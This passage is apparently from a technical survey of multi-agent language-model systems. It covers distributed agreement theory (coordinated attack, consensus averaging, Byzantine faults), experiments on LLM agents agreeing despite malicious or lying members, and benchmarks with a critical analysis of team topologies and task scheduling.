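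All these results concern finding the exact optimum in the worst case. Most real teams would accept a good plan that isn't optimal. Goldman and Zilberstein also identify useful classes of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

### The coordinated attack problem

Communication can also fail because messages get lost. Jim Gray formalized the best-known example in 1978, and according to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They haven't agreed on a plan in advance, and they can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

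General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" but doesn't know whether it arrived, so A won't attack until B confirms it. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so B waits for A to confirm that, and so on. Halpern and Moses (1990) point out in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that the generals can't coordinate the attack even if every message arrives.

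The proof works backward from the last message. Suppose some protocol guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of delivered messages. The sender of the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together, the receiver must attack even if the last message never arrives. The protocol would therefore work with one fewer message. Repeating the argument brings the number down to zero, but without any messages the generals don't attack.

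Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of what the generals know. They write $E\varphi$ if everyone in a group knows the fact $\varphi$, $E^2\varphi$ if everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge if this holds at every level:

$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

The difference between levels can matter in practice. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, since for all she knows her own forehead is clean. Neither can ever answer yes. If the father first announces to both that at least one of them is muddy, they learn nothing new about foreheads, but each can now work out that their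 own is muddy. When Bob can't answer yes the first time, Alice concludes that he must see mud on her. Telling each child privately would not have helped. Similarly, when an orchestrator messages ten agents separately, each agent learns the instruction but not that the other nine have it.

A joint attack needs common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels of "the sender knows that the receiver knows". Each delivered message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that when any message may get lost, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. The same holds if every message arrives but the delay has no limit. Even a small uncertainty about the delay can prevent common knowledge. Suppose a message carries no time stamp and always arrives either at once or after exactly one second. Then each further level takes another second, so the agents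 never reach common knowledge. With a shared clock and a time stamp on the message, they would have common knowledge of it after one second.

Practical systems use weaker guarantees. If one messenger in ten gets lost, independently of the others, A can send three and attack at dawn regardless. B attacks if at least one arrives, so A attacks alone only one time in a thousand. Other systems require only that everyone acts within a short interval of one another. The sites of a distributed database usually record a transaction at slightly different times, and for a moment their records disagree. But over a channel that may lose messages, no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will, even with no limit on the delay.

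Most agent systems deliver messages reliably, but they still face a version of the captured-messenger problem. A language-model agent can misread a message, or lose it later when its history gets too long, and the sender usually can't tell. An acknowledgement has the same weakness. Case and Order, the two programmers in the sorting example, could avoid the problem by adding both edits in a single merge, because the program would then never contain just one of the edits.

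### Agreement by repeated averaging

Often agents don't have to act at the same moment and only need to end up with the same number, such as an estimate of how long a job will take. In a simple method, each agent repeatedly replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers:

$$x(t+1) = W x(t)$$

Row i of the matrix W contains the weights that agent i uses, and each row adds up to 1. Suppose three agents are in a line, and each gives equal weight to itself and every neighbour:

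$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If they start with estimates of 14, 28 and 0 hours, they approach 16 hours.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 (middle) | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 14 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 15.6 |

The plain average of the starting estimates is 14, so the agents have not treated them equally. The weight of each estimate is given by $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3)$, whose entries add up to 1 and satisfy $\pi W = \pi$. The weighted average $\pi x(t)$ then stays the same from round to round, so it must equal the value on which the agents finally agree. The first column of W gives $\pi_1 = \pi_1/2 + \pi_2/3$, which means $\pi_1 = 2\pi_2/3$, and by symmetry $\pi_3$ is the same. The weights are therefore 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the middle agent's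 is larger only because of its position. The final value is (2 × 14 + 3 × 28 + 2 × 0)/7 = 16.

An orchestrator at the center of a star network gains much more influence from its position. If it has 19 workers and all agents use the same equal-weight rule, its starting estimate has 34% of the weight in the final value and each worker's has about 3%.

The speed of agreement depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value, according to Morbidi's lecture notes on consensus. Here that eigenvalue is 1/2, and the gap between agents 1 and 3 halves every round. A value close to 1 would mean slow agreement.

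Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, study a continuous-time version, in which each agent's value moves toward each neighbour's at a rate equal to the difference between them. If links run both ways and connect the whole network, the agents converge on the plain average of their starting values. They converge faster when the network's algebraic connectivity is higher. For twenty agents, this connectivity is about 0.025 in a line, 1 in a star and 20 when every agent is linked to every other. The fully linked network needs 190 links, while the line and the star need 19 each.

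But fast agreement isn't necessarily accurate. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) assume that each agent starts with the truth plus an independent random error. They prove that the final value approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks toward zero. In a star with equal weights, the hub's influence never falls below one third, so its error never averages out. If all agents listen only to one agent, they agree after one round and adopt all of its error. The result also depends on the errors being independent, but agents that run the same language model may make the same mistake.

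Averaging also requires every agent to follow the rule. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that a single agent that never changes its value eventually pulls all the others to that value. If two such agents hold different values, the group never agrees.

### Agreement with faulty members

Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty agent may do anything, including telling different agents different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which showed that three agents can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be faulty. The argument is about generals, but it applies equally to an orchestrator that tells two workers either to merge their code or to wait. Agreement here requires that honest workers do the same thing and that, if the orchestrator is honest, they do what it said.

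Suppose worker 1 receives the order to merge, and worker 2 reports that it received the order to wait. Either worker 2 is lying or the orchestrator sent two different orders, and worker 1 can't tell which. Because worker 2 might be lying, worker 1 has to follow its own order and merge. By the same reasoning, if worker 2 is honest and was told to wait, it has to wait. So if the orchestrator sends different orders to two honest workers, one merges and the other waits. The result is correct, but Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting informal arguments like this one. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt later gave short, rigorous proofs in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (1986).

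Adding a third worker solves the problem. Each worker tells the others what order it received and then follows the majority of the three reports. If one worker lies, the other two each have two true reports and one false one. If the orchestrator lies, all three workers have the same list of reports and reach the same decision. In general, agreement despite f faulty agents requires at least 3f + 1 agents. Approximate agreement, for example on a time to within ten minutes, requires just as many.

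Agreement also depends on how the agents are linked. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the classical condition that a network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it, must be greater than 2f, where f is the number of faulty agents it must tolerate. If only 2f agents connect two parts of the network, f of them might be faulty, and a receiver could get f true copies and f false copies of every message. With one faulty agent, the smallest network that works has four agents and all six possible links. With two, it has seven agents and at least 18 of the 21 possible links. Lines and stars have a connectivity of 1, so they can't guarantee agreement with even one faulty member. Exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages.

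These bounds assume that every message arrives unaltered, and that receivers know who sent it and can tell when one is missing. They also assume that an agent can lie about what another agent told it. If agents sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the 3f + 1 bound no longer applies. Worker 2 would then have to show an order signed by the orchestrator to claim that it had been told to wait.

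An agent can tell that a message is missing only if there is a limit on how long messages can take. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in the 1980s that when messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic method can guarantee agreement if even one agent might crash (recalled in Gafni and Losa, 2023, *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*). From the outside, a language-model agent that is still working on a long answer looks the same as one that has stopped. Designers usually set a time limit, which risks treating a slow agent as one that has crashed.

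### Tests with language-model agents

Two papers from 2026 tested whether language-model agents can agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no stake in which number they chose, so this should be much easier than agreeing on an objective.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents running the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each agent started with a random number. In every round, it sent all the others a proposal with a short justification and then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents held the same number and that number was one of their starting values.

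In Berdoz and colleagues' experiments, only 41.6% of runs without malicious agents succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. The larger model's success rate was 75.4% when its instructions didn't mention malicious agents, and 59.1% when they said some might be present, although none were. Success fell further when one to four malicious agents joined a group of eight honest ones. Runs usually failed because the group ran out of time, and rarely because it stopped on a bad value.

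In the runs without malicious agents, every agent could see every proposal, but the agents had no rule for choosing among equally good numbers. A rule such as "take the lowest starting number" would have let them agree immediately.

Anand and Pappas tested a simple filter to protect a group of agents from malicious members. The group had 15 honest agents running the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plus malicious agents that tried to pull them toward high or low numbers. The 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven malicious agents in such a group, but without the filter it often failed with only two. In ten runs at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, the group succeeded 80%, 10% and 0% of the time. The filter sorted the proposals and removed as many from each end as there were malicious agents, so each honest agent saw only the rest. With the filter,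 the success rate rose to 100% at all three temperatures.

The filter worked partly because the malicious agents proposed extreme numbers, which it removes. Nobody had told them about the filter, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer adversary could propose numbers inside the honest range. Even with no malicious agents, removing six proposals from each end raised success from 60% to 100% in ten runs. Perhaps the agents find it easier to agree when they see a few similar numbers instead of a long list. On a second network, where each agent received messages only from its neighbours, the agents already did well without the filter, and it added little.

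In both papers, a malicious agent sent the same message to every agent it could reach. With all-to-all links, the honest agents therefore received the same proposals, and any fixed rule for choosing among them would have produced agreement. The malicious agents never told different agents different things, which is the behavior that makes the 3f + 1 bound necessary, so the groups failed in an easier setting than the one the theory covers. However, these models are far smaller than the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to how stronger agents would perform.

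*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* applies similar trimming rules to language-model agents but adds a measure of confidence. The receiving agent calculates this measure itself, because a faulty agent could falsely claim to be certain.

### Pooling facts and detecting lies

Agents usually need to agree on something true, and working out what is true may require facts that only one of them has. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports two experiments on this problem with the company's Claude models.

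The first uses a design from psychology called a hidden profile. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and these facts, taken together, favoured the better option. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the choice was easy once the facts were pooled. In Halpern and Moses's terms, the group had distributed knowledge of the answer, meaning that someone who knew everything its members knew would know it.

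In the other experiment, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripts rather than language models. Each scout reported a different but overlapping part of the truth. One lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Anthropic compared the listener with a simple rule that trusted every scout and another that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. In the routing task, the accuracy of the cheaper Sonnet models fell to about 62% as the liar lied more often, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

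Anthropic argues that simply making agents more trusting, or less, would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the facts that everyone shares make option A look 75% likely to be the better one. One agent then reports a fact that, if true, proves that B is better. Another agent believes such reports with probability q and otherwise sticks to the shared facts. It puts the chance that B is better at

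$$q + 0.25(1 - q)$$

which is more than one half whenever q is above 1/3. With a fixed q above 1/3, the agent would follow every such report, which is right in the hidden-profile groups and wrong when the report comes from the lying scout. With a fixed q below 1/3, it would ignore them all and make the opposite mistake.

Agents can do better if their trust depends on both the source and what other reports say. The liar's claims conflict with other reports about the same facts. In a hidden profile, the unshared fact conflicts only with the conclusion the group was leaning toward, not with any other fact. An agent that distinguished these two kinds of conflict could do well in both experiments, and Mythos 5 did best in both. Such an agent would still be vulnerable to a liar who invents facts that nobody else can check. People often rely on reputation in such cases, but Anthropic notes that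 agents usually have no reputation to lose and meet no colleagues who remember them.

More trust also wouldn't help if an agent never mentions a fact that only it knows. Research on human groups has found that people sometimes keep such facts to themselves, or give up on them once a consensus forms. Anthropic's figures cover only the final votes, so they don't show how often either happened among the agents.

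## Which network shape suits which task

Every link that lets agents pool what they know also gives them more to read and write. In the most systematic test so far of which links are worth the extra work, Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Using a team lowered the success rate by 0.3% on average, but the effect on individual tasks ranged from a gain of 81% to a loss of 70%.

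### Five arrangements and their costs

The four teams are the independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid systems from the formal definition. They differ in how they reach an answer as well as in how they are linked. In an independent team, the aggregator joins the workers' outputs without comparing them. In a decentralized team, the workers debate until they settle on an answer. In centralized and hybrid teams, the orchestrator combines the results.

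The table shows roughly how resource use grows. The number of workers is n, and k is the maximum number of steps an agent may take (per round, if the team works in rounds). The number of debate rounds is d, and r is the number of orchestrator rounds. In a hybrid team, workers message each other in p rounds, with m messages in each.

| Arrangement | Model calls | Sequential depth | Message exchanges |
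|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | k | k steps | 0 |
| Independent | nk + 1 | k steps | 1 |
| Decentralized | dnk + 1 | d rounds | dn |
| Centralized | rnk + r | r rounds | rn |
| Hybrid | rnk + r + p | at least r rounds | rn + pm |

Sequential depth is the number of stages that must happen one after another, however many agents work at once. Counting it in rounds makes teams look faster than they are, because a round can contain several steps. In the experiments, a centralized team had three workers and ran for up to five rounds, with up to three steps per worker in each round. That allows 45 worker steps and five orchestrator calls. Even with the workers running in parallel, each round could require three worker steps and one orchestrator call in sequence, or 20 over five rounds. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, so the centralized team could take longer.

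Kim and colleagues report that a single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Independent teams needed 11.4 turns (58% more), decentralized teams 26.1 (263% more), centralized teams 27.7 (285% more) and hybrid teams 44.3 (515% more).

### Results by task

The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Within each benchmark, all arrangements had the same tools and task prompts. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

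| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web browsing) | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
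| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The large gain in financial analysis doesn't depend much on the shape of the team, since all four kinds of team beat the single agent by more than 50%. Shape matters more in web browsing, where decentralized teams gained a little, centralized teams gained almost nothing, and independent teams succeeded a third less often than the single agent.

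Traces from PlanCraft show how splitting a task can hurt. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall, which takes three turns. A centralized team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup takes a single call and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting job needed doing. The team spent much of its budget on messages about the other two jobs.

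In the financial task, one worker read news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Each could start without the others' results, and the orchestrator combined their findings at the end. A single agent had to search one source after another, and its search was shallow and too narrow.

The task graph from the sorting example helps explain the difference. In crafting, each step needs the output of the one before, so extra agents have nothing to do in parallel. In financial analysis, the branches meet only at the end, so agents can work on them in parallel. Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1 and suggested that using a team no longer helps above about 0.40. But Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) have almost the same score and opposite results. The score also depends partly on how much teams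 lost on each benchmark, so it can't independently explain those losses. Whether the subtasks depend on each other seems to be the better guide.

An orchestrator can notice what a worker left out, an advantage that the task graph doesn't capture. Agents overlooked information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases when working alone and in 8.3% under an orchestrator. Agents in hybrid teams, which have the most kinds of link, misread messages or interfered with each other in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams and 3.2% for decentralized ones.

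If only some of the agents can run on a strong model, it seems better to use it for the workers than for the orchestrator. Kim and colleagues tested three pairs of models on web browsing, each pair made up of a strong and a weak model from the same company. Teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator beat the reverse by 2, 5 and 5 percentage points. These differences are small for a test of 100 tasks, but all three favor strong workers.

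### How well the claims hold up

Kim and colleagues say that they matched compute by giving single agents and teams the same maximum number of steps and the same average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) Yet the settings they list allow a single agent 10 steps and a centralized team 45. Centralized teams also had nearly the same overall success rate as single agents but about a third as many successes per token, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The 4,800 average and the successes-per-token figure may count different things. If teams did get more compute, their losses in PlanCraft are more convincing, but some of their gain in financial analysis may come from the extra compute rather than the arrangement.

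To predict success rates, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression with 20 coefficients. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and measures of coordination such as overhead. In cross-validation, it explained 37.3% of the variance in held-out configurations. A version that used only ability, tools and number of agents explained 36.0%, so the measures of coordination added very little. Each of these measures has one value per arrangement, which the regression uses for all six benchmarks. The regression therefore reveals almost nothing about whether overhead, repeated work or something else made an arrangement succeed or fail.

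Even so, the regression picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a version that used only the models' ability. This is compatible with a modest R², because a regression can rank five arrangements correctly while getting all five success rates wrong. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the regression had already been fitted to other models' results on those tasks. When Kim and colleagues tried it with three newer models on web browsing, it wrongly chose the hybrid team for all three. Hybrid teams succeeded in 39% to 44% of tasks, while the best team for each model, centralized or decentralized, succeeded in 48% to 50%.

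*The 45% threshold.* The best-known result of the study is that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds in about 45% of tasks. It comes from two coefficients in the regression. According to these, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at z = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the regression predicts that extra agents do harm.

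The location of this threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient is significant before correction (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark (p = 0.105) or, separately, for testing 19 coefficients at once (p = 0.084). Kim and colleagues still call this saturation effect their most robust finding. But the coefficient that remains significant after both corrections is the one for the single agent's success rate by itself, which shows only that teams also do better on tasks where single agents do well.

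They also tested the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. But each combination used only 20 tasks, so one task changes a score by five percentage points, and the typical margin of error is about 20 points either way. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results also favours teams. In the nine combinations where the single agent scored below 45%, the best team always won, but the centralized team won only five times, tied twice and lost twice. A designer who has to choose the arrangement in advance would probably get results closer to the centralized team's.

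Chance can also produce the pattern by itself, as Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out. If the single agent is unlucky, its score is too low and the team's gain over it is too high. Let β be the true slope of the gain against the single agent's ability, and let λ be the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences. The measured slope then approaches

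$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

With λ = 0.8 and no true relationship, the measured slope would be −0.2. Small samples make λ smaller and the false slope steeper.

*Error amplification.* The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the teams give. When Kim and colleagues divided a team's failure rate by the single agent's, they got only about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates imply a ratio of 1.01 for centralized teams and 1.18 for independent ones, which means independent teams fail about 18% more often than a single agent. In the regression, neither the amplification measure itself (p = 0.66) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.33) was significant.

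### Tests on later models

Much stronger models have since replaced those in the study, but the study's own follow-up with newer models gives the threshold some support. On web browsing, GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 45% of tasks, and its best team raised this by only three percentage points. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash alone succeeded in 36% and 34%, and their best teams each raised this by 14 points.

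Yang and Shi tested the threshold on customer service tasks, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. They compared a single agent with a centralized team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser. The team passed basic technical checks, such as having few model calls cut short, in 13 combinations of model and task type, each with 50 tasks run three times. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of these combinations and tied in the other. The threshold predicts that a team will do better when the single agent scores below 45%, but in the two combinations where the single agent was clearly below that level, the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower. The team could use up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation. Without that limit, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many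 tokens.

However, the team had a serious design flaw. The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change records. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the experiment with it. They also tested only one kind of team, so a different arrangement might have done better. Their result is good evidence that the 45% threshold is not a safe rule for building such a team, but it doesn't show that teams can't help in customer service.

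*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of different sizes on all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench. The agents worked mostly in sequence, though a tester could send work back, and each agent read summaries from all the earlier ones. The table shows the average success rate over at least three runs.

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
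| GPT-5-mini | 29.6% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.7% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

Five agents used about 2.4 times as many output tokens as one, and seven used about 4.2 times as many. Teams of seven also ran out of time far more often. GPT-5-nano is the weaker model, so by the threshold it should have had more to gain, but it gained almost nothing. There may also be a lower limit, below which agents can't use each other's work. Sander and colleagues also ran a team of five agents on the stronger GPT-5.3-Codex. That team succeeded in 71.5% of tasks, but they didn't test a single agent on the same model.

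Teams of agents compare less well with single agents when both have the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. Across three model families, the single agents matched or beat the teams. The exception was when a single agent could no longer make good use of everything in its context, which is when splitting the material among several agents makes the most sense.

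The number of agents a team can use is also still open. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T for n agents,

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that each agent has too little left to reason with beyond three or four. But the curve rests on averages for five arrangements with at most four agents, and in their own test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents in a design where the agents share a datastore and nobody assigns jobs. It attributes the poorer scaling of other systems to agents reading without limit. On web browsing, the share of correct answers that relied on a document only another agent had opened grew from 9% with two agents to 24% with eight. The limit may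 therefore depend less on the number of agents than on how much each has to read.

None of these experiments compares a single agent with different teams on the strongest models of late 2026. Until someone does, the most reliable approach is probably to map which parts of the task depend on each other first, and to use a team only where several parts can proceed separately. The team should be compared with a single agent that has the same total budget.

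### Learning and pruning the links

A program can also choose the links. A simple method gives every possible link a probability and draws a network at random from these probabilities. The agents then attempt a training task in that network. If they succeed, the program raises the probabilities of the links they used, and otherwise it lowers them. After many tasks, it removes the links with low probabilities.

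GPTSwarm (2024), which treats a team as a graph with adjustable edges, was an early example of a learned network. G-Designer (2025) uses a neural network to draw a new graph for each task. MacNet (2025) studied how the number of agents affects performance. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), MacNet arranged more than a thousand agents in graphs without loops and found that, as agents were added, performance rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off.

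HELENA, the system by Mao and colleagues, combines several graphs instead of looking for a single best one. For each question, it starts from a simple team and tries out changes to roles, prompts and links. A trained predictor estimates how useful each resulting graph would be, so no agent has to run during the search. HELENA then picks three graphs that are both promising and different from one another. For two graphs a and b with quality weights $q_a$ and $q_b$ and similarity s, the selection score is the logarithm of

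$$q_a^2\, q_b^2\, (1 - s^2)$$

The similarity compares the routes information can take in the two graphs. Two graphs with weights of 2 and a similarity of 0.9 have a value of 16 × 0.19 ≈ 3.0 before the logarithm. Replacing one with a weaker graph that has a weight of 1.5 and a similarity of 0.3 to the other raises the value to 9 × 0.91 ≈ 8.2, so HELENA would choose the more varied pair.

HELENA merges the chosen graphs into one that contains all their links, then prunes this graph again at every turn. It scores the links into each agent and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, giving weak links exactly zero. For example, scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5 become weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the third link is not used that turn. Agents send each other short briefs instead of their full notes. At the end, the system checks the doubtful parts of the answer and replaces a part only if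 it finds clear evidence for a better one.

On eight benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, HELENA beat the best competing method on each by an average of 3.47 percentage points. Mao and colleagues removed its components one at a time. The average score fell by 2.88 points without the merged graph, 2.02 without link pruning and 3.52 without the final check, though that check has more to do with verification than with topology. The best evidence for HELENA's choice of graphs comes from a programming benchmark, where it scored 88.7%. Picking the three graphs with the highest predicted quality, regardless of similarity, gave 86.1% with nearly the same share of active links.

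HELENA's only single-agent competitor was Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer. The main comparison ran every method on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It included no single agent with the team's whole budget, which could have been used, for example, to write many answers and take the most common one. Yang and Shi cite 2026 work by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which automatically generated teams mostly did worse than a vote among five answers from one model, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much. HELENA's benchmarks also consist of self-contained questions, which Kim and colleagues argue favour teams because votes can correct mistakes before they affect any later step.

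Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOC*, leave the links alone and change what travels along them. Normally an agent reads only the messages from its direct neighbours. In the sorting example, this is why Order gets Case's plan only in Test's words. With multi-order communication, Order also gets Case's original message. The method works in four steps:

1. Find every agent whose output can reach the reader in at most two steps.
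2. Collect the original messages and put those from the most distant agents first.
3. Measure how similar the messages are, and have a small language model merge the most similar pairs into shorter ones.
4. Stop when the number of messages is within a set limit, such as seven out of an original ten.

Guan and colleagues tested the method with seven agents running Gemma-2-27B on six benchmarks. It raised the average score by 0.9% to 2.3% over the same team using ordinary messages. The gain was largest when the network had few links, which makes sense because messages then pass through more agents. On graphs from G-Designer, the method raised scores by 1.0% to 4.8% but used 11% to 40% more input tokens, not counting merging. Merging is also slow, taking about 80 seconds for a single question.

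This paper's comparison with a single model is weak evidence about teams. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone got 87.7% right, the ordinary team 92.3% and the team with multi-order communication 92.6%. But the single model wrote only 1,140 tokens in the whole test, while the ordinary team wrote about 490,000. The percentages fit a test of 285 questions. If the test was that long, the single model averaged four tokens per question, too few for any reasoning, and the team with multi-order communication got just one more question right than the ordinary team.

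Such small gains may not be real. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks under two set-ups that should have behaved identically, because the coordination feature that distinguished them could not yet have any effect. One set-up still scored 10 percentage points higher, but in a second run the difference was zero. Across all such pairs they compared, the differences ranged from −3 to +18 points, and seven of ten recent papers on coordination report gains smaller than 18 points. This noise depends on the model and the benchmark, and it is probably smaller for HELENA, whose scores average three runs on questions without a simulated customer. But neither Mao and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues report how much their main scores varied between runs.

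In all these systems, a program or a designer arranges agents whose models stay fixed. *Avalon-M1* instead trains the agents with rewards for group results and lets them work out whom to message. They sent private messages mostly through hubs, as in a centralized team, while nearly all of them followed a public channel. None of the systems that optimize links between fixed agents has this split between private and public communication.

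## Splitting a task and handing out the parts

However a team's agents are connected, someone must decide which agent does which part of the job. The usual starting point is a task graph, whose nodes are subtasks rather than agents, with an arrow wherever one subtask needs another's output. The arrows can't form a loop, because then none of the subtasks in it could start.

Suppose a company wants to change how a program stores its records. This involves four subtasks that must be done in order: design the new format, rewrite the code that uses it, convert the old records, and test the result. The company also wants to update eight help pages about other features, and none of these updates depends on any other subtask. Each of the 12 subtasks takes one agent one hour.

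### Total work and the critical path

The total work, written $T_1$, is the time a single agent would need for everything, here 12 hours. The critical path is the longest chain of subtasks that have to happen one after another. Its length $T_\infty$, here 4 hours, is how long the job would take with unlimited agents. With p agents, the finishing time $T_p$ satisfies

$$\max\left(\frac{T_1}{p},\ T_\infty\right) \le T_p \le \frac{T_1}{p} + T_\infty$$

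The lower limit holds for any schedule, since p agents can do at most p hours of work per hour and extra agents can't shorten the chain. The upper limit requires greedy scheduling, in which no agent sits idle while a subtask is ready to start. Stony Brook University's *CSE613 lecture 4* credits this result to Graham in 1968 and Brent in 1974.

MIT (2024) teaches a short proof in its course on software performance. All p agents can be busy for at most $T_1/p$ hours, because each such hour uses up p hours of work. In the remaining hours at least one agent is idle, so the others must already be working on everything that is ready. Each of these hours shortens the longest remaining chain by one, so there are at most $T_\infty$ of them.

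Four agents therefore need between 4 and 7 hours. A slightly stronger bound from MIT's *Homework 5*, $(T_1 - T_\infty)/p + T_\infty$, lowers the upper limit to 6, because the agents also get some work done in the hours when at least one is idle. If one agent starts on the chain while the other three update help pages, the team finishes in 4 hours. If all four begin with the help pages, the team takes 6 hours, two on the pages and four on the chain, with three agents idle during the chain. Both schedules are greedy. A greedy schedule never takes more than twice the best possible time, but starting the longest chain first is clearly better.

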